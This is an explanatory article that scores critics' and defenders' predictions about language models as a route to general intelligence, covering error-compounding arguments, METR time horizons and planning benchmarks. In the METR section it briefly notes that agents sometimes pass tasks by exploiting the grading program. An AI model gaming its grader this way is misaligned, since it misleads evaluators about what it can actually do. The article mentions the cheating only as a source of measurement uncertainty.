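# Predictions about language models as a path to general intelligence, checked against what happened

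## Language models, the two camps, and how a prediction is scored

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since about 2020, researchers have argued over whether these models lead to general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Critics have said that language models could not plan, do serious mathematics or reason about the physical world, and that the field would soon drop them. Defenders have answered that most of these gaps would close with scaling, which means increasing model size, training data and training computation together.

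Many of these statements were predictions, and enough time has passed to check a fair number of them. Checking is difficult because "language model" now covers several rather different systems, so a critic and a defender can both be right about different ones. Most of the predictions also didn't specify how to test them.

### How a language model is built

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Researchers call this method autoregressive because each token depends on all the tokens before it. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between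 one of the leading critics and a Google executive, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why the method suits text. The next word is uncertain, but the list of candidates is finite, so a network can assign a probability to each. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The network starts with random internal settings (its weights) and works through an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next, computes a penalty of −log p, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. No one has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Yann LeCun, the critic in that conversation, estimated in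 the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session of January 2025 that a typical training set has 20 to 30 trillion tokens and would take a person several hundred thousand years to read.

The range of training text matters as well as the amount. Dario Amodei, who worked on the early GPT models at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described this history to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Skills began to carry over only with GPT-2, which learned from a general scrape of the internet. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression on numbers that weren't in its training data. Prediction error also falls along a smooth curve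 as scale grows (the "scaling laws"), and much of the defenders' early case rests on that curve.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning addresses this. Developers train the model further on answers written by experts, then have people rate many of its outputs and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. LeCun thinks this stage will always leave gaps, because there are infinitely many possible questions, experts are expensive, and a model that looked brilliant on common questions can produce nonsense on a rare variant of one.

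Some problems need no human rater, because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program to see whether it works. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads the company Safe Superintelligence, described the simple version of the training to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model gets a problem and takes thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to reach a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to take the kinds of steps that tend to end in right answers, which in practice include long stretches of working, checking and starting again.

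The procedure is wasteful, as Sutskever pointed out, because the model learns nothing from an attempt until it ends. He expected developers to add a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. He had also gathered from social media posts, which are weak evidence, that companies were by then using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described unpublished company results in which test performance rose with the logarithm of training time on a wide range of these tasks, so that each tenfold increase in training gave roughly the same gain.

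Finally, a model can be given tools. The model can only output text, but other software can read that text, treat part of it as a request (run this code, search for that phrase, open this file), carry out the request and paste the result back into the model's input. Engineers call this software a harness. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door, and the harness to a clerk outside who acts on each slip. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of the harness for its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files and did not include the model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around one simple loop in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the cycle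 repeats.

### Three machines under one name

For scoring purposes there are three kinds of system. A plain language model answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. A reasoning model has had the further training on checkable problems and writes out long working before it answers. A model with tools can run code, search, or call a checker while it works.

Whether a language model can multiply two twenty-digit numbers depends on the kind of system. A plain model has to output the leading digit of the product immediately, although that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right. A reasoning model can write out the long multiplication line by line and copy down the result, with some risk of a mistake. A model with tools can write one line of code and report the result. In 2022 a critic could say with good reason that language models cannot multiply large numbers. That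 claim later became false for some systems but stayed roughly true of others.

Some critics anticipated this and worded their claims accordingly. The psychologist Gary Marcus published seven predictions about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, before OpenAI released it, and reprinted them in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, 2025). One was that GPT-4 "by itself" would not be a general intelligence, and that "without external aids" it would lose at the negotiation game Diplomacy to Cicero, a program Meta built to play it. LeCun likewise refers to a "pure LLM" (large language model), which does no search. He says systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs".

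When a model in a harness succeeds at something critics had said was beyond language models, the two sides can disagree about who was right. Marcus, who has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and programs, thinks he was. In November 2026 he told an interviewer, as Infobae reports, that companies all now wrap their models in conventional software and do not want to admit it. Defenders can reply that the model supplies the expertise, while the software mostly handles permissions, tools and memory and has no knowledge of the subject built in. Both descriptions seem fair up to a point, but neither changes what a person wrote at the time. A success with tools refutes an unqualified claim that language models could never be of use for a task, but not a claim about models "by themselves".

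### The critics

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years before starting the company AMI Labs. At the World Economic Forum session he named four things essential to intelligent behaviour: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. Language models, he said, "are not capable of any of this". He wants to replace them with systems built around a world model, an internal representation that predicts what state of the world will follow from the present state and an imagined action. He also argues that text by itself will never be enough, because a large training set holds about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone (16,000 waking hours at two megabytes a second). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina,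 2026) reported that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. He has no doubt, though, that machines will one day match people in every domain.

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, believes that general intelligence is achievable but that language models alone will not get there. He considers their recurring faults, such as confident falsehoods and unreliable reasoning, inherent to the technology. His frequent co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, has spent much of his career on common-sense reasoning and has written many of the test questions that the pair's criticisms rely on.

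Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, holds that language models cannot plan or check their own plans unaided, but can usefully propose plans for an outside program to check. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC puzzles, which test how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen, and co-founded the ARC Prize around them. In 2024 he called language models a dead end for general intelligence and said that OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years by drawing money and attention to them. Afifi-Sabet notes in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that he did accept that they could still become more capable and more useful.

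These four positions do not form a single theory. Marcus wants more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning. LeCun wants nearly everything learned, mostly from video, and wants the system to search for solutions in an abstract numerical space, never in words. Kambhampati recommends something close to a model that proposes answers for a checker to test, an arrangement LeCun calls a "very primitive" form of search. They also disagree about whether language models have a future. Marcus wrote in 2022 that they might be part of the eventual solution, while LeCun gave them three to five years as the central component of any AI system. Because a result can support one critic and count against another, each needs his own score.

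### The defenders

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, set out the optimistic case soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admits he was among those surprised that so large an increase did not run into diminishing returns. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

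Amodei traces his own version to *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, a document he wrote in 2017. He argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, such as raw computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. He says he still holds this view and thinks it applies to reinforcement learning too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the trends in computation and algorithms in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and found general intelligence by 2027 plausible.

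Sutskever is hard to place in either camp. He helped make scaling the industry's strategy, which puts him with the defenders, but in the 2025 interview he said the "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 was giving way to an age of research. He did not think a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Marcus quoted the interview approvingly. The Decoder (2025) then reported Sutskever's clarification that present methods would keep producing improvements without stalling, though "something important" would still be missing.

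Sutskever and Amodei agree that models need trillions of tokens to learn, while people need vastly fewer words. Sutskever takes this as a sign of a fundamental problem, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Amodei grants that there is a puzzle but guesses that it does not matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which also took a very long time to equip the brain, and adds that a trained model adapts well to what a user gives it. If he is right, more training of the present kind will keep improving models in new areas. Sutskever's view implies that companies will have to keep adding exercises for each skill they want, and that models will keep doing better on tests than at work.

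People in both camps also mean different things by "general intelligence". Marcus means the breadth and resourcefulness of human thought. Sutskever remarks that humans would not qualify under the usual definition, because they know little to start with and learn on the job. LeCun rejects the term and says human intelligence is specialised. Meta under him preferred "advanced machine intelligence", as he explains in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. A forecast of general intelligence can't be judged true or false until we know which meaning the forecaster had in mind.

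### Three kinds of claim, and what can settle them

"Language models cannot do X" is a claim about every language model, including those that nobody has built. One genuine success refutes it, but failures can't prove it because the next model might succeed. Still, if a model fails all of 300 problems drawn at random from some class, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate on that class is below about 1%. This follows a standard rule of thumb, which is to divide three by the number of attempts. The bound applies only to that model, with those instructions, on that class of problem.

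A proof based on how a system works might establish that it cannot do something, but only under the proof's assumptions, so a proof about one of the three kinds of system may not apply to another. A standard network does a bounded amount of computation for each token it outputs, however hard the question. Some problems are therefore out of reach for a plain model that must answer in one token, but the same argument doesn't rule them out for a model that can write ten thousand tokens of working first, because each token adds computation.

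A success counts against a critic's prediction only if the problem was not in the training data and the system is the kind the critic was talking about. Sutskever suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning exercises with published tests in mind, without quite meaning to, so a high score may reflect preparation for that particular test. Many critics' claims also include the word "reliably", and a single correct answer cannot refute them. Testing those claims requires a success rate and a threshold, such as 95% on two hundred new problems, but critics have seldom named a threshold.

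Defenders make the opposite claim, that X will come with continued scaling. One success would confirm this, but no failure can refute it, because a still larger model might succeed. It deserves the same suspicion as an unproved "cannot". In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) usefully distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version, that error falls as a power of the computation spent, makes numerical predictions that experiments can contradict. The strong version, that new abilities emerge as error falls, does not specify which abilities or when, so they judge it unfalsifiable.

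A claim that a particular model fails now is the easiest kind to check, provided the tester records the model, the date and the exact questions, but it also goes out of date the fastest. Several of Marcus's Christmas predictions were of this type. They concerned GPT-4, so later models can't prove them wrong. He has since argued from the accumulated cases that there is a limit in principle, writing of "hundreds of models, always the same failure modes". The strength of that argument depends on whether the newest models fail as often as the oldest, because a fault that persists at a tenth of its former rate is poor evidence of such a limit.

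A prediction that X will happen by date Y can be checked once the date passes, if X is clear. LeCun's three to five years, counted from January 2025, end between January 2028 and January 2030. Often X is unclear. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says that this came true at Anthropic and some other places, and that people wrongly took him to mean that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. Operationalization means turning a loose statement into a test with a stated task, threshold and deadline. Choosing the test after the result is known makes it easy to make any forecaster look right or wrong.

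### The verdict scale

Five verdicts cover the cases, and they apply to critics and defenders alike.

| Verdict | When a claim earns it |
|---|---|
| Borne out | A fair test of the claim as worded agrees with it: the event happened by the deadline, or the named system did fail |
| Refuted | A genuine counterexample exists, or the deadline passed without the event |
| Split | The claim is true of one kind of system and false of another |
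| Open | The deadline has not arrived, or the claim has no deadline and nothing has yet contradicted it |
| Unscorable | The wording is too vague for any result to count for or against it |

Critics may find the "open" row harsh. A claim that language models cannot do something in principle stays open if there is no counterexample and no proof, even after years of failures. Those failures can support only the more modest claim that the systems of a given date could not do it. The same rule applies to defenders' claims that models will "eventually" do something.

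### Scoring forecasts that come with a probability

A few people attach numbers to their forecasts, and for those a verdict is too blunt. Someone who gave an event 60% and someone who gave it 99% should not get the same mark when it fails to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

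Suppose five forecasters consider the same four events, and each picks one probability to use for every event. Three of the events then happen.

| Probability given each time | Score on each event that happened | Score on the one that did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

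Three in four of the predictions came true, so the forecaster who gave each one a 75% chance scored best. Forecasters who said 90% and 60% got the same score. The forecaster who said 100% every time did no better than the one who said 50%.

Forecasters also can't expect to improve their score by announcing a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the score they expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

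Amodei is one of the few in either camp who gives probabilities. He told Patel that in 2019 he thought scaling had about a 50% chance of working out, and that he now gives a 90% chance to "a country of geniuses in a data center" arriving within ten years. If it arrives by February 2036, he will score 0.01 on that forecast, and if it doesn't, 0.81, assuming everyone can agree by then on what counts as such a country. An average score over many forecasts is a better basis for judging a forecaster than a score on one. Altman said he was "confident" but gave no number, so his prediction can't be scored without inventing a probability for him.

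## The argument that errors pile up word by word

LeCun's case against language models rests partly on a short piece of arithmetic, and it comes closer to a proof than anything else the critics have offered. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a Harvard lecture that March, gave it one page, where the first line under the heading reads "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". Picture every possible answer as a path through a branching tree, with one token at each branch. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If e is the probability that any one token takes the model out of the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

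(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

With e = 0.01, that gives a 37% chance of a correct answer at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In Twitter posts, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he granted that training can reduce e but said it can never remove the problem. Halving e only doubles the answer length a model can manage at a given success rate.

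### What the formula takes for granted

The algebra is correct, but researchers dispute whether it describes real systems. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) names three assumptions in the argument: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The error rate clearly varies from word to word. A model that has written "the United States of" is very unlikely to get the next word wrong, while the choice of method in a proof may determine everything after it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If those key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the rest never do, a 1,000-token answer has 90 chances to fail and comes out right 40% of the time. The chance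 of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly than if every token had a 1% error rate. The decay would be slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text. If that number stopped at 20, an answer of any length would succeed 82% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues think something like this happens, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

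They also cite majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and software takes the most common answer. Voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, and they consider this gain incompatible with the formula. That seems wrong, because if each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers vary widely, the most common answer will usually be right, even if the formula holds exactly for every attempt.

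If e<sub>t</sub> is the chance of going wrong at token t given that everything before it was right, the probability of a fully correct answer is exactly (1 − e<sub>1</sub>)(1 − e<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − e<sub>n</sub>), whether or not the errors are independent. As n grows, this product approaches zero if the e<sub>t</sub> stay above some fixed positive level, but it need not if they shrink fast enough.

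Dependence between errors can also make them accumulate faster than LeCun's formula implies. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which each earlier error raises the chance of the next. The error rate at token t is about q(1 + c)<sup>t−1</sup>, where q is the rate with a clean start and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate reaches 0.7% by token 200 and about 14% by token 500. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not fit q or c to data.

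### What happens when a model can recover

Recovery changes the result far more. Suppose a model on track goes off it with probability e at each token, and a model off track returns with probability r. In the long run the two flows must balance. If x is the share of time on track, then ex = r(1 − x), which gives

x = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, x is 83%.

| Token | No recovery, e = 0.01 | No recovery, e = 0.001 | Recovery, e = 0.01 and r = 0.05 |
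|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 83% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.005% | 83% |

The last column gives the chance that the model is on track at that token, whether or not it made errors earlier. That is the right quantity for a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts, but not for a legal contract, where an error on page 2 stays unless someone goes back and corrects it.

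LeCun's phrase "outside of the set of correct answers" is ambiguous. It could mean that no continuation can now produce a correct answer. Recovery is then impossible by definition, but mistakes that the model later retracts don't count, so e must be well below the rate at which models make mistakes. The phrase could also mean that the model has written something false. That happens often enough to make an e of 1% believable, but a model can recover from it. The argument works only if e is as high as in the second reading and errors are as permanent as in the first. Newer versions explicitly assume permanence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the model's text and the correct text in a way that never lets later tokens reduce it.

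Recovery can come from several sources, the simplest being the text itself, since a mistake remains part of the model's input. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) started a small open model, Llama 3, on the false sentence "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. On other attempts it continued as if the sentence were true, so r was above zero but recovery was unreliable. Reasoning models correct themselves much more often, because their reinforcement learning rewards a right final answer regardless of how many mistakes came before it.

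Outside programs give models a stronger way to recover from errors. A model can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. A proof checker such as Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the software around the model can then discard the step and ask for another. If a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one wrong 10% of the time, it succeeds about 0.003% of the time without a checker. If a checker catches every bad step and the model gets three independent tries at each, the failure rate per step drops to 0.1% and the whole proof succeeds 90% of the time. In practice, though, a model may repeat the same mistake on every try, a valid step may lead nowhere, and a program's tests cover only some of its behaviour.

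Sawtell-Rickson adds that LeCun's own alternative, a world model, also accumulates errors when it predicts one state after another, because each prediction builds on earlier ones. LeCun proposes in his slides to use world models for model-predictive control, an engineering method that usually handles this by observing the world again and replanning after each action. That is a sensible answer, but it depends on correcting errors after they occur, which a language model can also do when it reads the output of its code after each run.

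### Failures in use and failures in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think the familiar argument misses a deeper problem, which lies in training. The formula concerns inference, when a finished model generates text from its own earlier output. In principle, such a model may have learned the task almost perfectly and still make occasional mistakes, which a program that checks the model's work and backtracks could fix. During training, however, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, never its own, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the task at all.

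Their test is a small maze in which d separate paths lead out from a central point. The input lists the links in random order and names a goal at the end of one path, and the model must write out the path to that goal. This is easy to do by working backwards from the goal. During training, however, the model sees the true path so far, so from the second point onwards it can get the next token right by looking up the one link that leads onward. It learns this lookup quickly and gets little signal about the first step, the only one that requires looking ahead.

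The researchers trained small Transformers (the standard design for language models) and a rival design called Mamba on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly but scored about 1/d on new mazes of the same shape, where d is the number of paths, as if choosing a path at random. When the researchers put a model on a random first branch, it nearly always followed that branch to the end. With five paths, success is about 20% however long the paths are, because almost all the errors happen at the first choice. Training the models to write the path in reverse largely solved the problem. Hiding the true earlier tokens during training helped only on some of the easier mazes.

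Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking program can extract a plan from such a model. That is too strong for their own task, where a checker that rejected wrong paths would find the right one after about d guesses on average. The conclusion is fair for tasks with too many possible plans to guess among. Their models also had to answer immediately, while a reasoning model could trace the path backwards before answering.

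*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that earlier theoretical work showed ordinary next-token training can avoid compounding errors entirely if some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true distribution of text. Realistically, no setting does, so the guarantee fails.

### What long tasks show

The best public evidence on how task length affects success comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. According to the blog emptysqua.re, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and the models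 have no time limit. Each model tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and a stricter version uses 80%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
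| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first four values come from the task suite METR (2026) introduced in January, when it estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures are probably a little high. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite, which had only about 230 tasks and none over 30 hours.

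METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The Astra figure comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Cheating adds another uncertainty, because an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the program that grades it. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of 16-hour tasks and passes another 15% by cheating. Its 50% horizon is above 16 hours if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as passes, and below 16 hours if they count as failures.

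Even with this uncertainty, the pessimistic numbers are wrong. An agent on a task of several hours writes far more than 1,000 tokens. If it couldn't recover from mistakes, it would need an error rate of about 7 in a million to finish 100,000 tokens half the time. Either models have become that accurate or they recover from mistakes, and a success rate alone doesn't show which.

One comparison suggests that written reasoning helps a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing any reasoning, compared with roughly a week when it works as an agent. The two figures come from different tasks, and written reasoning gives the model more computation as well as chances to correct its errors, so error correction can explain only part of the difference.

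### The gap between 50% and 80%

Models still succeed less often on longer tasks. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, which used an older task suite, estimated that the model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes. For Mythos Preview, the corresponding lengths are at least 16 hours at 50% and, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about 4 hours at 80%.

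If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, as in LeCun's formula, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon (log 0.5 divided by log 0.8). The measured ratios are about 5.5 for GPT-5 and at least 4 for Mythos Preview, which would mean success falls off more gradually than the formula implies. But METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At their largest, those two changes together would reduce a ratio of 5 to 1.6. The data therefore don't yet show whether errors compound at a constant rate.

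Models could still improve quickly if their error rate were constant throughout a task. Halving that rate only doubles the horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, but horizons have been doubling every few months. A constant rate would also leave models unreliable on long tasks. A model that succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

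Results outside METR's checkable tasks are worse. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the tools. METR's November update also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model needs something to reveal its mistake before it can recover, and this kind of work has no quick test.

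### Verdict: split

LeCun has kept the argument but qualified it. According to Sawtell-Rickson, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence of errors was a strong assumption. The trade site PPC Land reported that by September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors". According to a listener's notes on a 2023 talk (bitdribble, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*), he also allowed that a planner or a chain of written reasoning on top of the model could solve the problem.

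The claim holds for a plain language model on problems where one wrong step spoils the answer and nothing prompts the model to revisit that step. It is false for reasoning models and models with tools. They still generate one token at a time, but they now complete tasks far longer than the formula allows at an error rate around 1%. Neither written reasoning nor tools require giving up autoregressive generation, which LeCun blamed for the problem, though he could still call them a "major redesign".

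## The claim that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati claims that language models cannot plan in what his group calls "autonomous" mode, meaning without outside help. This claim is easier to check than most because the group published a test in 2022 and has used it on new models ever since.

### What counts as a plan

Planning has a narrow meaning in this research. A problem consists of a start state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action is possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid only if each action's preconditions are true when the plan reaches it and the goal is true at the end. Because the rules are explicit, a program can check any plan, and most researchers use one called VAL.

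*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) builds much of its test on Blocksworld, an old exercise in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block on top of the red one.

| Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; nothing is on orange |
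| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on it, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, nothing is on red | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail immediately because the yellow block is in the way. GPT-4 solved this problem, but it also unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one, so its plan had six actions when four were enough. The plan still counted as valid because the basic test accepts any plan that works.

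Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but different words. Picking up becomes "attack", putting down becomes "succumb", unstacking becomes "feast" and stacking becomes "overcome". A block with nothing on it has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". The solution above becomes "feast yellow from orange, succumb yellow, attack orange, overcome orange from red".

A classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, handles the ordinary and scrambled versions identically because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about stacking blocks, and could solve many ordinary problems by writing plans that resemble ones in that text. The scrambled version removes that help, so the drop in score roughly measures how much the model relied on it. The measure is rough because misleading words might also lower the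 score of a system that can plan. Later models may also have been trained on the scrambled version, so the group uses versions with random strings for names as well.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported the first results in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Only about 3% of the plans written by two versions of GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM reached the goal without an error. People given the same problems did much better. The researchers took this to confirm that "LLMs can't plan in autonomous mode".

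A revised version published that May added GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues gave each model one worked example and then 600 Blocksworld problems, none with more than five blocks. The original GPT-3 solved 6 of them and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34%. GPT-4 solved 26 when the problems used misleading names and 12 when they used random strings as names. GPT-4's average across all the domains they tried was about 12%.

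They had other reasons to suspect pattern matching. When they changed the worked example on problems that InstructGPT-3 had solved, its accuracy fell sharply. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 more Blocksworld problems raised its accuracy to only 20%. GPT-4 also did not reliably do better on problems with short solutions, which are easier for a program that searches.

Kambhampati's group explained this by dividing planning into two parts: knowing what actions exist and what they do, and ordering those actions so that none interferes with another. Models are good at the first because they are trained on so much text, but the second usually takes search. On this account, a model asked for a wedding plan looks competent because almost any sensible list is acceptable.

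Larger plain models did better on the ordinary problems but hardly improved on the scrambled ones. By September 2024 the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no plain model had reached 5% on the scrambled ones. Telling GPT-4 what each scrambled word stood for raised its score on the scrambled problems only to 10%.

### The first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview that month. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) on the same 600 problems, the scrambled set, and a new set with random strings. They compared it with Fast Downward, a standard classical planner.

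| Version of the 600 problems | o1-preview: solved | o1-preview: average time | Fast Downward: solved | Fast Downward: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |
| Misleading names | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% | 0.27 seconds |

The jump in o1-preview's score on scrambled problems matters more than its near-perfect score on ordinary ones, because earlier models had scored close to zero on the scrambled problems. The model also cost more to run, at about $42 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer for almost nothing.

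The gains did not extend very far. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24%. The researchers also changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible but wrote complete plans for 54. The researchers said OpenAI seemed to have capped the amount of reasoning in this early version, which may have lowered its scores.

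Kambhampati's group responded by distinguishing o1 from plain language models, which they argued do "approximate retrieval", producing something close to what they have seen. They called o1 a "large reasoning model" that does approximate reasoning. Because OpenAI had kept the design secret, they could only guess that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to choose useful reasoning steps. Whether a reasoning model still counts as a language model is a separate dispute, but the group had conceded that the earlier verdict did not automatically apply to o1.

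### Pairing a model with a checker

The group's own proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with a separate program that checks its plans. The model writes a plan, and a checker such as VAL goes through it step by step. If a precondition of an action fails, the checker reports which one. The software passes that report back to the model and prompts it for another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

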